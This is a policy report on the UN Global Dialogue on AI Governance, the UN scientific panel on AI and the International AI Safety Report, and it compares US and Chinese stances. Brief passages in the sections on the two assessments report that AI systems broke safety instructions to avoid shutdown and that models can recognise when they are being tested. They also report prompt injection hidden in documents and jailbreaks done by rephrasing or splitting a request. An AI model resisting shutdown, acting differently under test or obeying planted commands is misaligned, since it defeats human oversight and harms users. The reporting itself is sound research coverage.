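The third purpose would have given the meetings a practical use. Such an incident might be a cyberattack by AI agents that spread across borders faster than any one agency could contain it, and other governments would want to know how it happened. The members also hoped that regular contact between countries that disagree would help them cooperate in a crisis.

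The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI compared the link between the panel and the dialogue to the one between the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the annual UN climate conference. The comparison somewhat overstates the dialogue's authority, because governments at the climate conference negotiate under a treaty they have ratified, and the Advisory Body did not propose a treaty on AI. It also discussed an international AI agency but did not include one in its seven recommendations.

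### What governments kept in the Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming international cooperation. The Compact covers internet access, data, online safety and AI. In the AI section, governments committed to two of the Advisory Body's seven proposals and replaced the others with weaker or more general ones.

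| Advisory Body's recommendation | What governments agreed in the Compact |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | To establish one |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | To start one alongside existing UN meetings, with no set frequency and no mention of incidents |
| AI standards exchange | No exchange; a call for standards organisations to work together |
| Capacity development network | No network; a promise to use existing UN and other programmes |
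| Global fund for AI | No fund; a request for the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways of financing capacity-building |
| Global AI data framework | No framework; a UN working group on data governance in general |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | No AI office; a request for a proposal for a wider digital office |

The two ideas that were adopted, the panel and the Dialogue, were among the cheapest, and neither gave the UN authority over governments or companies. The wider digital office, now the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), helps to organise both.

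The Compact left open how long the Dialogue would last, who would run it and what it would produce. Governments handed those questions to two co-facilitators, ambassadors who hear each side's demands and write successive drafts.

### How the text changed in 2025

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the talks. They held the first consultation on 17 January 2025 and issued the first full draft on 19 March, according to the timetable on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. Governments had gone through that draft five times by 12 May. Four revisions followed, and the last three show most clearly what was in dispute.

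| Subject | Revision 2 (4 June) | Revision 3 (24 June) | Revision 4 (17 July) | Adopted text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Six | Seven, adding open-source software, open data and open models | Seven | Seven |
| Capacity-building as a topic | "Capacity gaps", with no detail | Adds access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills | As in revision 3 | As in revision 3 |
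| Place | Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027 | Alternates between the two cities | Alternates | Alternates |
| Military AI | The preamble describes the Compact as non-military | The resolution does not cover it | The Panel and Dialogue may not cover it either | As in revision 4 |
| Political result | A chapter on AI in the 2027 review of the Compact | A separate resolution on AI governance before the review | A declaration negotiated by governments, which others could endorse | "Common understandings" agreed in consultations |

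The main pressure for change came from the Group of 77 and China, the largest coalition of developing countries at the UN, for which Kenya negotiated. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reports that in mid-June the group would not support the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*. The group wanted arrangements that would help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws, but the revision's whole entry on capacity was two words long. The group also insisted that governments should have the leading role.

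The co-facilitators published a third revision a week later, and the group had asked for much of what they added. The draft now had a full description of capacity-building as a topic and a separate paragraph on how UN agencies should support it, but it did not provide any money.

The group also wanted "a clear outcome for the dialogue", as the Group of 77 (2025) recalled when the Assembly adopted the resolution, but it had less success with this. The third revision came closest, because a separate resolution would have required governments to negotiate a full text on AI governance. The fourth revision, the United Nations draft of 17 July, replaced this text with a declaration, and the adopted resolution replaced the declaration with "common understandings", with no particular form. The published drafts do not identify the governments that resisted a stronger result.

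Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that campaigns for human rights in digital policy, complained that the first revision had promised all kinds of participants a full part in the Dialogue, while the second confined them to a single plenary segment. It urged governments to avoid "purely state negotiated outcomes". This put it at odds with the Group of 77, whose main aim was an agreement between governments. Global Partners Digital also warned that excluding military AI might leave out systems with both civilian and military uses, some of which clearly affect human rights.

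On 17 July, the co-facilitators tried to close the talks by putting the fourth revision under a "silence procedure", which meant it would be considered accepted unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day (United Nations, 2025). The wording changed again before August, so at least one government had probably objected. The Assembly adopted the final version without a vote on 26 August 2025, and Iraq spoke in support on behalf of the Group of 77 and China.

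### The rules in resolution 79/325

The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also created the scientific panel. For the Dialogue, it sets these rules:

- **Length and place:** up to two days a year, next to an existing UN meeting, alternating between Geneva and New York.
- **Participants:** governments and "all relevant stakeholders", in a plenary that includes a segment for senior government representatives.
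- **Agenda:** the panel's annual report and discussions of seven topics: safe, secure and trustworthy AI; capacity gaps; the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI; compatibility between national approaches; human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight; and open-source software, data and models.
- **Leadership:** two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed and one from a developing country, whom the President of the General Assembly appoints.
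- **Result:** a summary, which the co-chairs write themselves.
- **Money:** existing UN resources, plus voluntary contributions that the UN must make public.

Governments do not negotiate or vote on the co-chairs' summary. This lets the co-chairs record a disagreement instead of leaving the subject out, but it also means no government has agreed to anything in the summary.

The Dialogue meets half as often as the Advisory Body proposed, and sharing incidents is not one of its tasks. A government could still raise an incident, since the topics include safety, but nobody has to collect reports or follow them up.

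In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) expressed concern about the funding rule. ODET had only a handful of secure posts and depended heavily on voluntary funding, at a time when the UN was cutting its workforce. Mishra and Manger wanted clear rules for vetting donors, so that technology companies could not use contributions to gain political influence. Manger works on UN AI governance at the German foreign ministry, though she wrote in a personal capacity.

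The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue at a meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, as Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* reported. The first working session was more than nine months away.

### Preparing for Geneva

The co-chairs for 2026 were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, their countries' ambassadors to the UN. They grouped the seven topics into four themes:

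1. the opportunities and wider effects of AI
2. AI divides between countries, including capacity-building and open-source AI
3. safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including compatibility between national approaches
4. human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

Six months of consultations produced more than 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that over half came from Asia and Africa. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in their submissions, while most other groups put safety first, according to the Brookings Institution's *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

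This ranking helps explain why the UN's AI agenda differs so much from the Bletchley summit's, since developing countries are the majority in any meeting open to all governments.

### What happened on 6 and 7 July 2026

Guterres opened the session by calling for a global system of AI governance and warning against letting people "vibe-code" humanity's future. Vibe-coding means writing software by telling an AI model roughly what one wants. He proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue's rules exclude that subject.

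A Swiss journalist also raised the Advisory Body's idea of a global fund, noting that Guterres had promised to send the Assembly a recommendation for one. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's President, replied that the fund would be ready around the time of the next Dialogue but could not give an amount, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

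Over the two days, participants heard the panel's preliminary report, discussed the four themes and listened to national statements. UN agencies presented an enlarged online directory of their AI work. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records a UNESCO official saying that the directory lists 623 capacity-building projects, only 87 of which involve more than one UN body. The directory is probably one of the more useful results of the Geneva meeting for a developing country looking for help, but it also shows how little the agencies had been working together.

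Published attendance figures vary a good deal:

| Figure | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Written submissions, not people | Co-chairs' press briefing |
| More than 3,000 | Participants | CADE's account of the co-chairs' summary |
| More than 4,000 | Participants | Co-chairs' press briefing on the first day |
| More than 4,200 | Participants | EU diplomatic service; EJIL: Talk! |

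The lowest number is easy to mistake for attendance because Tammsaar gave it to reporters alongside the number of participants. The gap between 3,000 and 4,200 is harder to explain. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from a civil society project on digital policy, gives 3,000, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, gives 4,200. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not come.

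The number of countries is also uncertain, but less so. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reports delegations from 163, while the EEAS reports more than 170. Either way, some of the 193 member states did not attend, although all of them could.

### The split over human rights

*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, compared the statements that governments delivered. It found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Türkiye, Japan, the Group of 77 and China, or the Group of Friends that China and Zambia founded. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for human-centric AI "grounded in international human rights law". The paper concluded that countries are divided over whether AI governance should rest on human rights.

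That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a government with only a few minutes to speak may leave out a subject it does not oppose. Japan led the work on the G7 code, which covers risks to human rights. The Group of 77 and China accepted a resolution that makes the protection of human rights one of the Dialogue's seven topics. The statements do show that many governments will not raise human rights unless someone else does first, which could matter a great deal when they have to choose a short list of priorities.

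Tammsaar was much more confident. He told reporters that human rights were "a foundation for all of it" and that he had heard this strongly in consultations around the world.

The scholars also found agreement on access to AI and the ability to govern it. This theme came up repeatedly, and they thought it the most likely to lead to real commitments. They found very little in the statements about where governments could deal with AI as a threat to peace and security.

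### The part the United States played

The United States took part at working level. Its speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, while dozens of other countries sent ministers. According to Tanner and colleagues, she talked about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. An attendee from the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) noted a similar emphasis on AI as a new industry that would bring large benefits if widely adopted.

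The choice of speaker fitted American policy. In February 2026 the White House had publicly rejected global governance of AI, and the United States and Paraguay had cast the only votes against the scientific panel's members. But a month before Geneva, a State Department official saw some value in international coordination on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026). The United States had also let resolution 79/325 pass in 2025 without asking for a vote. By attending, it could hear what others wanted and put its own view on record without promising anything.

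The EU's statement was closer to the purpose of the meeting. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, stressed that a credible and independent scientific baseline was needed and warned of a race to the bottom.

### What the co-chairs concluded

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

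- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, connectivity, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
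- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

No government seems likely to object to any of these. The second describes the world, and the fourth is partly an argument for the Dialogue itself. Child protection is the most specific, and Tammsaar thought countries could put aside their ideological and political differences on it.

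The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These disagreements cover most of what governments would need to settle before agreeing on any common rules.

### Is the Dialogue only talk?

Six months before the Geneva session, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) warned in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that it could turn into two days of scripted statements, and they proposed six practical outcomes to prevent this. López said in Geneva that governments and others had told her they wanted "more than simple speeches". Her main response was a Partnerships Hub, a voluntary platform where participants list projects already under way. The hub may help people find partners, but it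 doesn't require any new commitments.

Several experts at a Brookings event later in July called the session a glass half full, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear, according to Tanner and colleagues.

The case for the Dialogue is that every country can take part. A small developing country outside the G7 and the network of testing institutes can speak there on the same terms as the United States or China. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), De Mooij called this universality the UN's main advantage and also its greatest difficulty, because it makes agreement on anything substantial harder.

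Both sides are right about the first session, but the criticism is partly about the rules. Governments gave the 2026 Dialogue no power to adopt anything, so it could not have produced an agreement however well the co-chairs ran it. It could still find out what countries want, and it did that fairly well. The 1,500 submissions and the national statements make it much clearer than before that most governments care first about capacity.

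A more serious weakness is that the Dialogue has no role in AI incidents. Governments can tell one another about an attack or a failure that overwhelmed their agencies without agreeing on how to regulate AI. Such reports would be awkward for the countries involved, and some would never make them. But a voluntary reporting system would give the Dialogue something to do that did not require 193 governments to agree on a text.

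### New York and the 2027 review

On 16 October 2026, Baerbock's successor as President of the General Assembly appointed two new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They will run the second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside the UN's annual science and technology forum.

Their job is harder than the first pair's because, besides writing a summary, they must hold consultations among governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The resolution does not define that phrase, so the result could be a short list of subjects for future work or a longer statement of principles. Neither would be legally binding. The co-chairs must take account of the earlier summary and of contributions from companies, researchers and civil society, but only governments take part in the agreement.

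For the second session, some civil society groups have asked for help with visas for participants from developing countries, more speaking slots, and continued online and regional consultations, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The visa request is especially relevant to a session in New York, since the United States decides who may enter the country.

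The common understandings will then feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The Center on International Cooperation expects the review in September 2027, while Tanner and colleagues place it in May, at the same time as the second Dialogue. September fits the resolution better because the review belongs to the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens that month.

Governments may also use the review to decide whether the Dialogue continues. The resolution does not make clear what happens if they make no decision. It provides for annual meetings with no end date, but it names a host city and a partner event only for 2026 and 2027, and it leaves the "continuation of the terms of reference" to the review. Participants at the Brookings event took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

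## Why are there two international scientific assessments of AI?

There are two international scientific assessments of AI because two groups of governments asked for one. The governments that met at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) in November 2023, and it now focuses on the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) in August 2025 to study AI's opportunities, risks and effects more broadly, and to report to the Global Dialogue. Both summarise existing research rather than doing their own. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel.

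### Who writes the Safety Report

The Safety Report was modeled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). Mila is a research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. Its staff and staff from the UK's AI Security Institute form the report's secretariat.

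An interim version, the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, was ready in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second on 3 February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. Two shorter updates came out between the two editions. The encyclopedia entry *International AI Safety Report* dates the first, on capabilities and their implications for risk, to 15 October 2025.

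More than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to advisers nominated by governments, to senior researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and to companies and civil society groups. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The writers chose which comments to accept, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text.

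According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one adviser for the second edition. The countries included China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The advisers gave technical feedback and had no veto. The United States nominated nobody. It had supported the first edition, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to back the second.

### What the 2026 edition found

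The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition is limited to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the new UN Panel. It makes no specific policy recommendations, but aims to help governments with the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may choose measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof may act too late.

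The evidence dates from before December 2025. By then, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The same systems still failed at simple tasks such as counting the objects in a picture. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably less than 10% of the population did.

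Bengio and colleagues divided the risks into three groups:

- **Malicious use:** In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** The writers judged that the systems of the time could not yet escape human control, but were getting better at relevant skills. Models had more often begun to distinguish tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous capability.
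- **Wider effects on society:** Overall employment had not changed, though there were signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing. A small share of people who used AI companions showed signs of greater loneliness.

The International AI Safety Report found that attacks on models had become harder, but that users could still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps. It recommended no law in response, but explained why several imperfect safeguards together work better than one.

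### The Panel's rules

The UN General Assembly set out the Panel's design in resolution 79/325. The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers. No more than two members can share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible.

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so after appointment. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. It also does not specify who decides whether a conflict is serious, or what happens to a member who has one.

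The Panel must produce one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, it can tell governments how well a safeguard works, but should not tell them to require it. It can also issue thematic briefs and consult outside experts.

The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, they chose Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

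### How the UN chose the members

The UN's scientific panel on AI drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Approves 40-Member AI Panel Over U.S. Objection* reports that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office, ODET, reviewed them. Guterres announced his list of 40 on 4 February 2026, according to Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026).

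The General Assembly could have appointed them without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel cannot regulate anything, so her objection makes more sense as opposition to any UN role in AI. The UN's meeting summary gives no reason for Paraguay's vote.

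Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member. Ukraine's representative said the member had close links to Russian institutions, including a role managing a leading state-owned bank, and that this was a possible conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not vote against just one member.

The United States, China and Germany each have two members on the Panel, and 34 other countries have one each. The American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, took part even though their government voted against the list.

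### What the Panel reported in July 2026

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. In between, its members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers seven domains:

- AI science and where it is heading
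- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Panel warned mainly that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It was most worried about AI agents, because the institutions that oversee software usually assume that a person approves each important step. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Attackers who hid commands in documents or code had tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts.

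The members also looked at who controls the technology. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Companies produced 91% of that year's notable models. Companies therefore make many of the decisions about safeguards and when a model is ready for release.

Much of the report is about why the same technology helps in one place and fails in another. In India, AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. The screening saved thousands from blindness because a network of clinics was already there to treat them. In contrast, translation software for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has translated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides".

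The Panel's best example from education is an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better at maths practice than those without AI, and students with a tutoring system that gave hints and guided them through each step did 127% better. In a later assessment, however, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The tutoring system reduced this harm, so the tool's design mattered as well as access to it.

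The evidence on jobs was mixed. Employment had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but Danish researchers had found almost no effect. The Panel could not say whether higher productivity in particular tasks would raise economic growth, how much AI increases the risk of an engineered pandemic, or which governance measures work. It counted more than 40 types of measure and found that few people had tested their effects.

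The short timetable probably affected the quality of the report. According to the executive summary, more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the chapter on the economy the claim is that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. Readers who see only the summary could mistake an American figure for a global one.

The Panel also strayed from its non-prescriptive mandate in places. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. At the launch, Ressa went further and said that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). These opinions are reasonable but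 harder to defend as summaries of evidence.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticises the Panel's definition of AI. The definition describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who design and train them, and Salvaggio fears that policies based on this wording will overlook those people's responsibility. The Panel does refer to them elsewhere, for instance when it describes design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. Salvaggio agrees with that passage but thinks that much of the report undermines it.

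Another complaint is about the global AI fund Guterres has proposed, which the Panel said "may help" countries without their own computing power. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* points out that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. In that case, the fund would increase access without giving the country much more control.

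### How both differ from the UN climate panel

The IPCC is the usual yardstick for both assessments, but governments have much more control over its work.

| | Safety Report | Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit | General Assembly resolution | Its member governments |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Climate change, its effects and possible responses |
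| Authors | A writing team under one chair | 40 members whom the Assembly appoints, with UN drafting staff | Experts, who assess the evidence and draft the reports |
| Government control | Nominated advisers comment on drafts | The Assembly appoints the members but does not approve the text | Governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary line by line |
| Speed | About once a year, with updates | Once a year, with optional briefs | Six to seven years per cycle |
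| Main audience | Policymakers, especially at the AI summits | All UN member states, through the Dialogue | Governments, including those at climate talks |

The IPCC's procedure for approving summaries is slow, and governments can use it to weaken a sentence they dislike. But a government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it later. No government has accepted the findings of either AI assessment in this way.

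In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke compared the Panel with the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart. He argued that such bodies need to balance government involvement, because too much damages their scientific credibility and too little can make their findings irrelevant to policymakers. He also noted that the older bodies' long cycles allow extensive review, and that the Panel's thematic briefs will get less scrutiny than its annual reports.

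Speed probably matters more than formal approval for assessments of AI. One study the Panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. An assessment of AI agents that took six years would describe systems that nobody used any more. Without formal approval, however, the writers have to persuade governments afterwards, which is harder with a government that opposed the project from the start.

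### Do the two assessments duplicate each other?

The two assessments overlap in content and personnel. The Panel uses the phrase "evidence dilemma", citing the 2026 Safety Report. Both assessments warn that models can recognise when they are being tested, that nobody can recall an open model after its release, and that AI may be reducing demand for young workers. Two of the Panel's members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were also senior advisers to the Safety Report.

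A government that reads both assessments will find some of the same studies in each. It should not treat agreement between them as independent confirmation, because they share a leading author and one relies partly on the other. Producing two annual reports also takes more of experts' limited time than producing one.

The first argument for keeping both is that they cover different subjects. The Safety Report has about 130 pages on general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to manage them, with a separate section on biological and chemical weapons. The Panel's report covers seven much broader domains in fewer than 40 pages. It has far more on farming, children's rights and African languages, but it lists biological and chemical misuse by non-state groups among its evidence gaps and leaves out military topics.

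The two assessments also differ in which countries can see them as their own. Three African countries nominated advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, while eight members of the Panel come from Africa. According to Newsday, Guterres said the Panel would let all countries "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. A government that had no part in the Bletchley process may find it easier to use a UN report, even where both reports reach the same conclusions.

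The Panel's first report adds little to the Safety Report on frontier risks except newer examples. The most important is Anthropic's Mythos model, which in early 2026 helped find software flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades. The two reports overlap little on most other subjects, especially since the Safety Report narrowed its scope. The Panel could most simply reduce the remaining overlap by relying on the Safety Report for frontier risks and focusing its own work on uneven access and effects.

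Bengio is well placed to arrange this, since he knows what each group is planning. But because he has a role in both assessments, anyone who thinks he overestimates the danger of losing control of AI can cite that as a reason to doubt both. The large writing team and the Panel's 40 members limit his influence over the texts, but probably not his effect on how the public sees them.

### How independent is the Panel?

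When governments designed the Panel, they disagreed about how much influence they should have over it. Oweke, who had represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations article that these countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any means of government influence. The resulting resolution does not specify how the Panel should set its working rules, whereas at the IPCC all member governments decide them together.

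Governments can still try to influence the members by other means. On the day of the vote, China urged them to make capacity-building a "core issue". The UK asked them to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. In July the Panel said that its report reflected a "broad consensus" and that no member had to endorse every point, but it did not explain how it had settled disputes.

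The Panel's independence from the UN itself is less clear. According to Oweke, governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, and were unwilling to let ODET run the secretariat alone. In practice, ODET coordinates it under the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, with note-takers from agencies such as the ITU and UNESCO. Staff from the United Nations University help with drafting and, according to the United Nations report, answer to the Panel on content.

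That arrangement protects the members from direct instructions, but two of their suggestions would benefit the UN. One is the global fund, and the other is a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists, which they described as "one promising option". The members may well have reached these views on their own, but this would be easier to believe if the Panel had explained which alternatives it considered.

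Governments agreed more readily that technology companies should not influence the Panel. Even so, Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Excluding everyone with such links would be difficult because industry funds so much AI research. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed limiting industry-linked experts to three per working group and creating separate advisory councils for industry and civil society. The resolution contains neither measure, but it allows at most two members from any one company or other affiliation.

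The Panel also depends on donations. It names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objected that the report does not state how much they gave, and that naming donors does not by itself manage their influence.

The dispute grew in September 2026, when the British outlet Byline Times reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had also financed AI companies it assessed. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) identified the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

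Such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding. The July report is critical of the leading developers, warning that assurance of safety largely depends on their goodwill and that their market power could lead to high prices and weak accountability. But funders can also influence which questions researchers ask, and that is difficult to detect in a finished text.

The UN's main safeguard for members' independence is their legal status as experts on mission. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and must follow UN rules on conduct. Digital Watch reported that Guterres called their assessments "independent and impartial". These safeguards address donors who tell members what to write, but do less about members who avoid offending a donor because their research depends on its money.

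The Safety Report raises similar questions, since the British government provides part of its secretariat and AI companies comment on its drafts. The report lists its contributors and reviewers, so outsiders can at least look for conflicts of interest. The Panel could go further by publishing its members' disclosures, the size of each donation and the rules for when a member must step aside. It could do so before its next annual report, which is due at the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page.

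## How did US and Chinese policy toward these venues diverge?

In 2023 and 2024 the United States and China often supported the same texts. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, and each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution. After the change of administration in January 2025, the US government rejected global governance of AI and concentrated on partnerships that it leads. China kept supporting the UN's work on AI but also proposed its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In July 2026, 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai.

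### What changed in Washington

President Joe Biden's administration led the first General Assembly resolution on AI and hosted the first meeting of the network of safety institutes. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and three weeks later the United States refused to sign the Paris statement.

The new administration set out its policy on international bodies in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. Most of the plan is about removing regulations, building data centres and speeding up adoption at home, but a short passage on governance lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the ITU among the bodies that had proposed AI frameworks. The White House supported cooperation among like-minded countries but wrote that too many of these efforts favoured "burdensome regulations" or vague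 codes of conduct that promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values. It also complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

The objection to codes of conduct is a little surprising, because the best-known one, the G7's, is voluntary and the United States helped write it. But the White House did not propose leaving any of these bodies. It told the State and Commerce Departments to use the country's position in them to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. NIST later gave almost the same reasons for staying in the network of testing institutes.

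Under the plan, the White House also wanted to export the full set of American AI technology, from chips and models to applications and standards, to countries willing to join an American "AI alliance". It warned that these countries might otherwise turn to rivals.

### The United States at the UN

On 24 September 2025, the day before the Global Dialogue launched, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that progress depended more on free citizens and sovereign nations than on bureaucratic management.

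Trump had sounded more open to the UN the day before Kratsios spoke. He promised the General Assembly an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The two speeches are compatible if the administration objects to a UN body that supervises AI but not to using AI for a security purpose the administration chose.

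Later US conduct mostly fits that reading. In 2026 the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration and sent an adviser to the Dialogue, neither of which could bind it. Its vote against the members of the scientific panel fits less well, because the panel cannot bind it either.

### The partnerships Washington preferred

The main American alternative is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Its founding declaration is non-binding. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The new partners included the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan. El Salvador also joined, less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the UN Dialogue in Geneva.

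At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which supports a pro-growth approach to AI. The administration is therefore willing to collect signatures for international AI texts, as long as they concern growth and supply chains.

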